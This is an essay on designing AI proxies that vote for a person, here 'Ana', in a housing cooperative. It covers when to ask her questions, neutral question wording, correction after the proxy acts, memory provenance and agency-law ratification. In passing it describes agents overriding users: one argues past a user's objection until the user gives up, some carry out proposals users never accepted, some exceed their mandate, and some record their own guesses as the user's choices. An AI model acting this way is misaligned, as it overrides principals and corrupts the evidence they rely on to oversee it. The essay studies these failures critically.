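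When users of the question-answering system could correct a wrong answer, the new method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason didn't produce the same behaviour. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing its answer. A proxy built on a strong reasoning model may therefore still need a separate procedure for deciding when to ask.

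The users in these experiments were language models, which give more helpful replies than people do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Nineteen participants held facts that a planning agent needed and answered its questions over 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%.

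If Ana says only "that's wrong," the proxy can switch sides on a yes-or-no vote, but when there are more than two options it can't tell which one she prefers. It also doesn't know what she objected to, so it learns little it can use next time.

### Finding the fact that changes the decision

Tang and colleagues mainly studied whether agents ask about the right things. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses, in which a person knows facts that are missing from the records. An optimisation program measures how much each fact matters by calculating the loss still possible under the safest plan if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. If one plan is best either way, the fact doesn't matter to the decision.

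A fact can be important without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true prices of maltose and glucose syrup both reduce the maker's profit, but only the maltose price changes which blend is best. Learning the glucose syrup price wouldn't help the maker choose a blend. The benchmark pairs many of the useful facts with useless ones that sound just as important. For example, it is useful to know that one vehicle must be back by 10:00, but not that another must be back by 10:40.

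When facts were missing, four recent models produced first plans that were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that did not. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and uncovered only 37% of the facts it needed. The rules may have made the task harder than ordinary conversation. People were to answer only questions about a specific object, so asking "Any other constraints?" revealed nothing.

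Ana's proxy could make the same mistake by asking whether she would like lower fees. She would say yes, and the proxy would still not know how to vote. Asking whether she cares about privacy would probably not help either. A useful question has a plausible answer that would change the vote, such as whether the fee cut is large enough for her to accept an insurer receiving data from her flat.

### When to ask, and asking for later decisions

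Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value as an agent works through a task. They removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. In more than 6,000 runs, the effect of the delay depended on what information was missing.

On a set of short tasks using software tools, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start. The rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal 30% of the way through, and by 70% it was no better than for agents that never learned it (40%). Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer. It raised success from 33% to 46% if it came early, and still helped a little halfway through.

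The pattern was less clear in other tasks. In code-repair tasks, learning the goal at the 90% point still raised success from 46% to 71%. In a set of office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The usual advice to settle the goal first is sensible, but the experiments don't support a fixed deadline.

Models left to themselves tended to ask late. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

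A proxy negotiating a contract for Ana should find out early whether she wants one at all, so that it doesn't waste work on the terms. A single vote involves little work, so the main reason to ask early is to give her more time to reply. If she has a 25% chance of answering each day, she has about an 87% chance of answering within a week. Asking a week ahead is then worth about 7.9, compared with 3 for asking the day before. The proxy may have to ask again if someone amends the proposal, so it should also make sure the terms are reasonably firm before asking.

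Some answers help with later decisions as well as the current one. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which learning a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because each time it would lose a net 0.10. But over four tasks the answer gains 0.20, so asking once is worthwhile.

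Wang and colleagues tested this with synthetic users who had 27 attributes, such as seat and dietary preferences, and a series of tasks such as booking travel and arranging meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were useful enough to justify the burden of asking were so only because they were used repeatedly. An agent that judged questions by their value to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also counted future tasks learned 80.3%.

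The second agent probably asked too much. A planner given each user's answers and all the future tasks in advance would have learned only 44.9% of the same preferences. Over ten tasks, the second agent's net utility was only slightly higher than that of the agent that considered just the current task (6.755 against 6.664). Both did better than asking nothing, which scored 6.289. Asking about everything scored 4.918 because the burden of the questions outweighed the benefit of the answers. The planner also never asked about these preferences before it first needed them. So a proxy can consider a question's future benefits without asking its principal about decisions that may never arise.

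For Ana, this could justify a question that wasn't worth asking before. After subtracting 3 for the burden of the question, asking about the sensors is worth 1, while voting is worth 2. Suppose an answer would also improve two later votes on household data by 4 each. With a 25% chance of a reply, this adds 2 to the value of asking, raising it to 3, which is 1 more than voting.

### When the question shapes the answer

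These calculations assume that an answer reveals a view the principal already has, which can be doubtful. Low and Duys describe a parent whose view of a social media ban depends on whether the agent asks about children's mental health or about the power of the state. Each question draws attention to one of the parent's concerns and leaves out the other, though neither question is false or obviously unfair.

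Low and Duys point out that the agent also chooses what to save in its memory and how to interpret a vague reply. If Ana writes "fine, I suppose", a proxy could record consent, reluctance or lack of interest. Keeping her exact words and the question she was answering would let her check the proxy's interpretation later, and would prevent a casual remark from turning into a firm preference.

A less reliable answer is worth less. Suppose that Ana is certain to reply, but there is a probability *a* that what she says on the bus matches the view she would reach after an evening with the contract. A vote that follows her reply is worth

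10*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 10(2*a* − 1)

If her answer is 80% reliable, asking has an expected value of 6, or 5 after subtracting the burden of asking. If it is 60% reliable, the expected value is 2, the same as voting without her answer, so asking isn't worthwhile if it imposes any burden. With a burden of 1, asking is better only if her answer is more than 65% reliable. Explaining the question clearly is therefore more valuable than sending it sooner.

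Even this correction assumes there is a considered view for Ana's reply to match. If she forms her preference while answering, her reply is a decision rather than a report, so it can't be inaccurate. It still gives the proxy an instruction and the authority that comes with it, which a prediction can't, whether or not she held that view the day before. But the instruction is worth less as an expression of her will if the proxy got it by mentioning only the lower fees.

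### How to write the question

A good question to Ana would put both sides in one message. The proxy could write: "On Thursday the cooperative votes on a plan to cut your monthly fee by £15. In return, sensors in your flat would send data to an insurer. You have voted for lower fees and against hallway cameras, so I can't tell from those votes what you'd want here. Would you vote for it, vote against it, or abstain? You can also say you don't know. If you haven't replied by Wednesday evening, I will abstain."

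The message describes the conflict in terms of Ana's own votes, so she can see why the proxy is asking her. It leaves out the proxy's 60% forecast because she might adopt that guess as her own. If she wants a recommendation, the proxy can give one after she has said what she thinks. Someone who helps another person make a decision has a similar duty to explain the options without steering the choice.

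The order in which Ana hears the two sides could still influence her. The proxies in the cooperative could mention the fee first to half of their principals and the data first to the other half. A large difference between the groups would show that order matters, but not which individuals it had swayed. Asking Ana twice, with the order reversed, would check this more directly, but she may remember her first answer or resent the repetition.

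The proxy should tell its principal that she can answer "I don't know," because people who have no view will often produce one if the question seems to demand it. If she gives that answer, the proxy should not count it as partial support. Looking at more of her old votes is unlikely to help, so the proxy should offer her the contract, ask for a postponement, or abstain.

Dong and colleagues limited their agents to questions with a fixed list of answers to keep the calculation manageable. Such a list can be too narrow for an unfamiliar question. Ana might be happy with the sensors if the data never left the building, which she couldn't express with a "yes" or "no". Room for a comment would let her say so, and the proxy could then support an amendment.

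Telling the principal what the proxy will do if she doesn't reply gives her silence a clear meaning. The American form for shareholder votes similarly has to disclose how management will vote if the shareholder marks no choice. Knowing the default also helps the principal decide whether to reply. If the proxy plans to abstain and she is content with that, she can ignore the message.

### Asking about a value or about a case

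The proxy could ask Ana about the sensor proposal or about the underlying value, for example whether data about her home should ever go to an outside company. An answer about the value could settle several future votes and give the proxy a reason it could show her for each one.

People agree with general principles more readily than with their consequences. Ana may say that no data should ever leave her home and then welcome a smart meter that sends readings to the electricity company. A proxy following her statement would have refused the meter. Large investors have had a similar experience with written policies. In *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos describe two trials of Proxywise AI, their system for applying an investor's policy to shareholder votes. Its recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than the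 investor's own past votes had, often because the policy was written in general terms. Their remedy included adding examples.

A personal proxy should usually ask about the case first, then ask how far the answer extends. If Ana votes against the sensors, the proxy can ask whether she would also object if the data stayed in the building, or if it went to the electricity company. Each answer distinguishes between two possible principles that both fit her earlier votes. The follow-up question should be optional, since its benefit comes later and she may have had enough of the subject.

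### The burden of many questions

Most experiments apply the same penalty to every question. Dong and colleagues do too, but acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. The tenth question in a week is probably more annoying than the first, and a principal who receives too many may stop reading them. Suppose that trivial questions, such as what colour the bicycle shed should be, have reduced the chance of Ana replying in time from 25% to 10%. Her answer about the sensors would still improve the vote by 8, but the expected improvement from asking is now only 0.8. That is less than the penalty for asking, so the proxy would no longer consult her about her home.

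Asking also reduces Ana's privacy. To find out why she dislikes cameras, the proxy may have to learn about a burglary or a former partner, and its provider may keep the answer. Wang and colleagues count this risk of disclosure separately from the effort of answering. A proxy can reduce the risk by asking only for what the vote requires, such as whether Ana objects to sensors, and asking why only when the reason matters.

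People differ in how often they want an agent to check with them. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) includes this among 31 settings for how a user likes to work with an agent. Simulated users hinted at their preferences without stating them, and agents that adapted scored 7.6% higher on user experience on average, with gains from 3.6% to 11.6% depending on the model. Language models played the users and gave most of the scores, so the size of the benefit for real people is uncertain. The finding is still a good reason to let Ana decide how readily the proxy should interrupt her, perhaps by choosing how many questions a month she is willing to answer. With a fixed number, the proxy would have to save its questions for the votes where they matter most.

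### Rules for asking in existing designs

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that personal AI agents trained on their users' past actions should vote on their behalf in DAOs. The agent would usually vote on its own, but would ask the user when it was unsure how they would vote and judged the issue important. This rule is easy to understand and captures much of the value-of-information calculation, because the user's answer is usually most valuable when uncertainty and stakes are both high.

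Treating doubt and importance as two separate tests can miss some questions that are worth asking, however. If a right vote gains *S* and a wrong vote loses *S*, a certain answer improves the decision by

2 × (1 − *p*) × *S*

where *p* is the proxy's confidence in its best guess. For Ana's vote this is 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 8. Now suppose that the cooperative proposes to sell the building, that *S* is 100, and that the proxy is 95% sure she would refuse. An answer is worth 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10, more than in the first case, although few people would call a proxy that is 95% sure "unsure". The degree of confidence that excuses a proxy from asking should therefore rise with the stakes. The rule also takes no account of whether the user is likely to answer in time.

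BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with Buterin that DAOs have low turnout and concentrated power but rejects delegation. BeTrueCore, a rival project, would have people vote for themselves under cryptographic protection so that nobody can watch them. Secrecy could protect voters from social pressure, but it would not help someone who has no time to read 40 proposals, which is the problem delegation is meant to solve.

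Tools for large investors use a simpler rule. Goodwin's *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, March 2026) describes a system from Tumelo that returns "For", "Against" or "Refer". The software applies objective rules, such as voting against a pay rise above a set limit. If a rule calls for judgment, such as whether a proposal is material to the company, the system gathers the voting history and other evidence and leaves the decision to the investor's staff. Goodwin's reason is that training gives different models different biases on such questions.

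Tumelo puts the system's accuracy at 99.2%, compared with about 84% for general-purpose models. These figures measure accuracy in answering questions about company documents. They don't measure how well the system recognises votes it should refer, which matters more for a personal proxy.

Proxywise AI has broader criteria for review. It sends an item to a reviewer if the policy is ambiguous, contradictory or dependent on context, or if there isn't enough information to make a recommendation. The reviewer gets a list of specific points to consider. The software also gathers evidence before it forms a recommendation, so that an early conclusion is less likely to determine which evidence it finds. Koster and colleagues expect about 10% of items to need judgment, and consider identifying those items reliably the real test of the system. Their trials were still at an early stage and ran alongside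 the investors' existing procedures.

Either system would refer Ana's vote to a person, Tumelo's because the vote calls for a subjective judgment and Proxywise AI's because her values conflict. As the companies describe them, neither trigger depends on the stakes or on how much of a burden the referral is. This suits an investor that employs people to answer such questions before every deadline. But Ana has no staff, and nearly every choice her proxy makes depends to some extent on her subjective values, so with either trigger it would refer almost all of them to her.

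A personal proxy could use the value-of-information calculation for ordinary votes and keep a short list of matters it always refers to its principal. The list would cover acts outside its mandate, such as consenting to the release of data from Ana's flat. If Ana doesn't reply, the proxy must leave the consent form unsigned.

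## Correcting the proxy after it has acted

If Ana's proxy votes on the sensors without consulting her, she can still object afterwards. Most designs rely on this, including Event Horizon's agents and ExxonMobil's standing instruction. Reviewing the proxy's decisions usually takes her less time than answering its questions, and the proxy can act while she is asleep or abroad. But review protects her only if she looks at what the proxy did.

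### Who comes back to check

Habermolt gives some evidence on how often people check what their agents have done. Its users can edit any opinion, ranking or statement their agents produce. A language model compares every unreviewed action with the user's stored memory and scores the risk that it misrepresents them. Every week, the platform emails each user about the recent action with the highest score and links to a page where they can edit it, withdraw it or have the agent rewrite it. Even so, Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a Habermolt-hosted agent had ever revised one.

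This way of choosing the headline may miss pure guesses on questions the user never considered. The language model can spot a conflict if the memory shows that a user opposes surveillance and the agent wrote in favour of it. But if the memory contains nothing on the subject, there is nothing for the opinion to contradict, so a guess may get a low risk score. A better email would also give priority to actions that had little support in the user's record.

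A principal's silence is weak evidence of approval when she reads few of her proxy's notices. Suppose Ana would object to 30 of every 100 votes her proxy casts on unfamiliar proposals, but reads only 10% of the notices. She would object to 3 votes and stay silent about 97, including 27 she would have opposed. Her silence about a vote raises the chance that she would approve of it from 70% to only 72%. If she read 90% of the notices, her silence would raise it to 96%.

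Some of Habermolt's silent users may have been content. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents represented 746 Americans in discussions, and the participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. But those agents had just interviewed the participants on the topic, so they had better evidence than an agent working from an old profile. Other silent users may not have cared enough to look. Low and Duys point out that people don't bother to check their agents when the outcome won't change anything.

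The Habermolt users who told their agents what was wrong often objected to how strongly a claim was worded rather than to the position itself. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. Of 12 such exchanges, 9 ended with a saved revision. In one of the others, a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

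Because these corrections come from people who chose to respond, they can't show how often the agents are wrong. Ana's proxy could get a fairer estimate by picking a few past votes at random and asking her how she would have voted, before showing her how it voted.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

When Ana objects to a vote, she may mean "you got me wrong" or "I have changed my mind". Low and colleagues acknowledge that Habermolt can't distinguish between the two, and suggest asking users which they mean when they make the revision.

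If the proxy misread Ana's vote against cameras, its record of her preferences was wrong from the start. It should correct the entry, count its own March vote on the sensors as an error when it estimates its accuracy, and re-examine other votes that relied on the same reading. But if she wanted the sensors in March and turned against them in June after a data leak, the March vote matched her preference at the time. The proxy should then keep the old preference on record with the dates it applied, add the new one, and leave its accuracy score unchanged.

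Ana may also have had no view until she saw the vote, so the proxy should let her reply "I hadn't thought about it before". The proxy can use her new view from then on, but her reply doesn't show that its prediction was wrong.

Being represented can change what people want. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after each process. Their own allocations moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they joined the discussion themselves. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely divide a budget the same way twice. Still, if Ana objects to a vote after reading her proxy's rationale, she may be reacting to the rationale rather than expressing a view she already held.

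Software can try to infer the kind of correction from its wording. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has a language model look for phrases such as "changed my mind about". This would miss many cases, because "I don't want sensors" could be either kind of correction. Another of the system's prompts merges old and new information into one summary, which can hide how the person's view developed. Asking Ana to choose between three replies would be more reliable.

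### Decisions a correction doesn't reach

Correcting a proxy's profile changes only what the proxy does next. When a Habermolt user corrects their agent's memory, opinions the agent has already submitted in similar deliberations stay the same. The user has to find and revise each one, which takes longer the more active the agent has been.

Suppose Ana's proxy concluded from her vote on cameras that she objects only to being filmed, and has cast six votes on that basis. She corrects it about the sensors, but the other five votes stand. Low and colleagues recommend dividing an agent's memory into separate entries and tracing each one to the contributions it shaped. The proxy could then list the five votes, show which are still open, and offer to change those. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of AI assistants that people talk to, says the hard part is applying a correction to pending decisions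 that relied on the old information.

Correcting the record doesn't guarantee the agent will behave differently. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memories distort agents' answers, a user asked for resources on Indian classical music theory. The agent found suitable ones but still linked them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island rhythms. *HabitusMem* (2026), which labels memories with their current status, found that a label makes a constraint available to an agent but doesn't ensure the agent obeys it. After a correction, Ana's proxy should rerun the old question to check whether the new entry has had an effect.

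Whether a correction helps also depends on whether the action can still be undone. Habermolt recalculates a group's result whenever someone edits an opinion or ranking, but a cooperative that has counted its votes and signed a contract is unlikely to do the same. If Ana objects the next day, she can tell the other members that she disagrees or ask for another vote, but the sensors may still go ahead because of her vote. She should therefore be able to review the vote before the count. The proxy could cast a provisional vote three days early, or tell her how it intends to vote.

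### When guesses become evidence

A proxy can also mislead itself by storing its guesses as if they were the principal's choices. Suppose it estimates the chance that Ana will accept a deal involving household data with a simple rule:

chance of yes = (yes votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Ana has never voted on such a deal, so the estimate starts at 1/2. The proxy votes yes on the sensors because of the model default and records the vote as hers, which raises the estimate to 2/3 (67%). After ten such guesses it reaches 11/12 (92%), although Ana has still expressed no view. If the proxy asks her only when it is less than 80% sure, it will stop asking after three guesses. It will also appear more accurate in tests, because some of the "correct answers" will be its own votes.

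The guesses also make later corrections less effective. If Ana then votes no herself, the estimate falls only to 11/13, or 85%. If the proxy had left its ten guesses out, the estimate would have stayed at 50% until her vote and then fallen to 33%.

The remedy is to mark each entry by its source: a choice Ana made herself, a proxy vote she read and approved, or an inference she has not confirmed. Unconfirmed inferences should not count as evidence of her values. Votes she approved should count for less than her own choices, because seeing the proxy's vote may have influenced her.

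Existing memory systems often lose this distinction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested it with pairs of conversation histories. For example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one history and moves on without accepting in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. A pair counts as correct only if the assistant gets both right. Across four small, inexpensive models and six memory conditions, the best result was 23% of pairs correct.

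Giving the models more information could make them worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to one memory system, Alibaba's Qwen model carried out 53% of ignored proposals, up from 26%. Also recording whether the user had accepted each proposal raised Qwen's score on the pairs from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, but left Google's Gemini near zero. Labelling the entries was therefore not enough to make the models reliable. Chen and colleagues improved behaviour further by adding a separate layer that records acceptance and checks consequential actions against it.

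Other people's preferences can enter the record in the same way. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that never overwrites a fact, links each fact to its source messages, and lets the user undo any memory. The system still sometimes stores a sister's or colleague's preference as the user's own. The links would at least let Ana trace such a mistake to the messages it came from.

### Adopting an act the proxy had no authority for

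Some corrections concern authority rather than accuracy. Ana's proxy may vote on the sensors, so a wrong guess is still an authorised vote. If it also signed a licence for data from her flat, it would exceed its mandate, and she would have to decide whether to adopt the signature. Agency law calls such adoption ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as the principal's consent to an unauthorised act after the fact, which binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. For software, the doctrine is again only an analogy.

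The consent must be informed and specific. In one of DeMott's cases, *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled a client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund run by the state bar. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money, but the court held that this didn't clearly follow, because nothing he signed indicated that taking it would ratify the settlement.

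A principal's silence can amount to ratification, but generally only if the principal knows what happened. North Carolina's model jury instruction, *Agency—Ratification* (N.C.P.I.-Civil, 2019), covers a principal who knows the facts but stays silent to keep the benefits if the deal turns out well. That principal must reject the whole deal within a reasonable time or be bound by it. The principal has no duty to investigate, though a jury may infer knowledge from facts that would have made the truth plain to a person of ordinary intelligence. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court found no ratification where a principal had received and sold property before learning that his agent had exceeded his authority in buying it.

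A principal can sometimes be responsible for an agent's acts even if it avoided learning about them. The Ninth Circuit's *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019) concerned a company that owned student loans. Its audits had found debt collectors calling borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to be called on, but it kept accepting the payments. The court held that a jury could find that the company had ratified the calls if it knew about unlawful calls, or knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated.

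By these standards, an unread email would not usually show that Ana had adopted the data licence. Her silence would be stronger evidence if she had read the terms and then taken the discount for months. A provider that treats every missing reply as approval uses a weaker test than courts apply to human agents.

Most legal systems also prevent a principal from ratifying only the attractive parts of a deal, so Ana couldn't keep the discount and reject the data licence granted in exchange. German law lets the other party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal. The same rule would be a good default for anything a proxy does outside its mandate, provided nobody acts on it in the meantime.

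Withdrawing authority, by contrast, affects only future acts. Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but under section 3.11, outsiders may still be entitled to rely on the agent's apparent authority. So if Ana dismisses her proxy, she should also tell the cooperative.

### What to record when the proxy extrapolates

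The proxy should write its record when it acts, because a language model asked later can invent a plausible reason that had no part in the decision. For the sensor vote, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Full text of the proposal, with its date and version |
| Evidence | Ana's votes against hallway cameras and for lower fees; nothing about data leaving her flat |
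| Confidence | 60% yes with her record, 58% without it |
| Decision | Provisional yes vote; inferred by the proxy and not confirmed by Ana |
| Alternative | Abstain; vote no if she objects to an insurer receiving the data |
| Deadline | Ana can change the vote until 6 p.m. on Thursday |

The two confidence figures would show Ana that her record made almost no difference. The evidence should link to her actual votes and messages, because a summary can obscure where a statement came from, when someone made it, or whether they later corrected it. *Voice Agents* calls this "provenance loss".

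The notice to Ana needs only the question, the vote and the deadline, with a link to the full record. If she replies, the proxy should add her exact words to the record and note whether she was correcting a mistake, changing her mind or forming a view for the first time. If she doesn't reply, the entry should stay marked as the proxy's own inference, even after the deadline.
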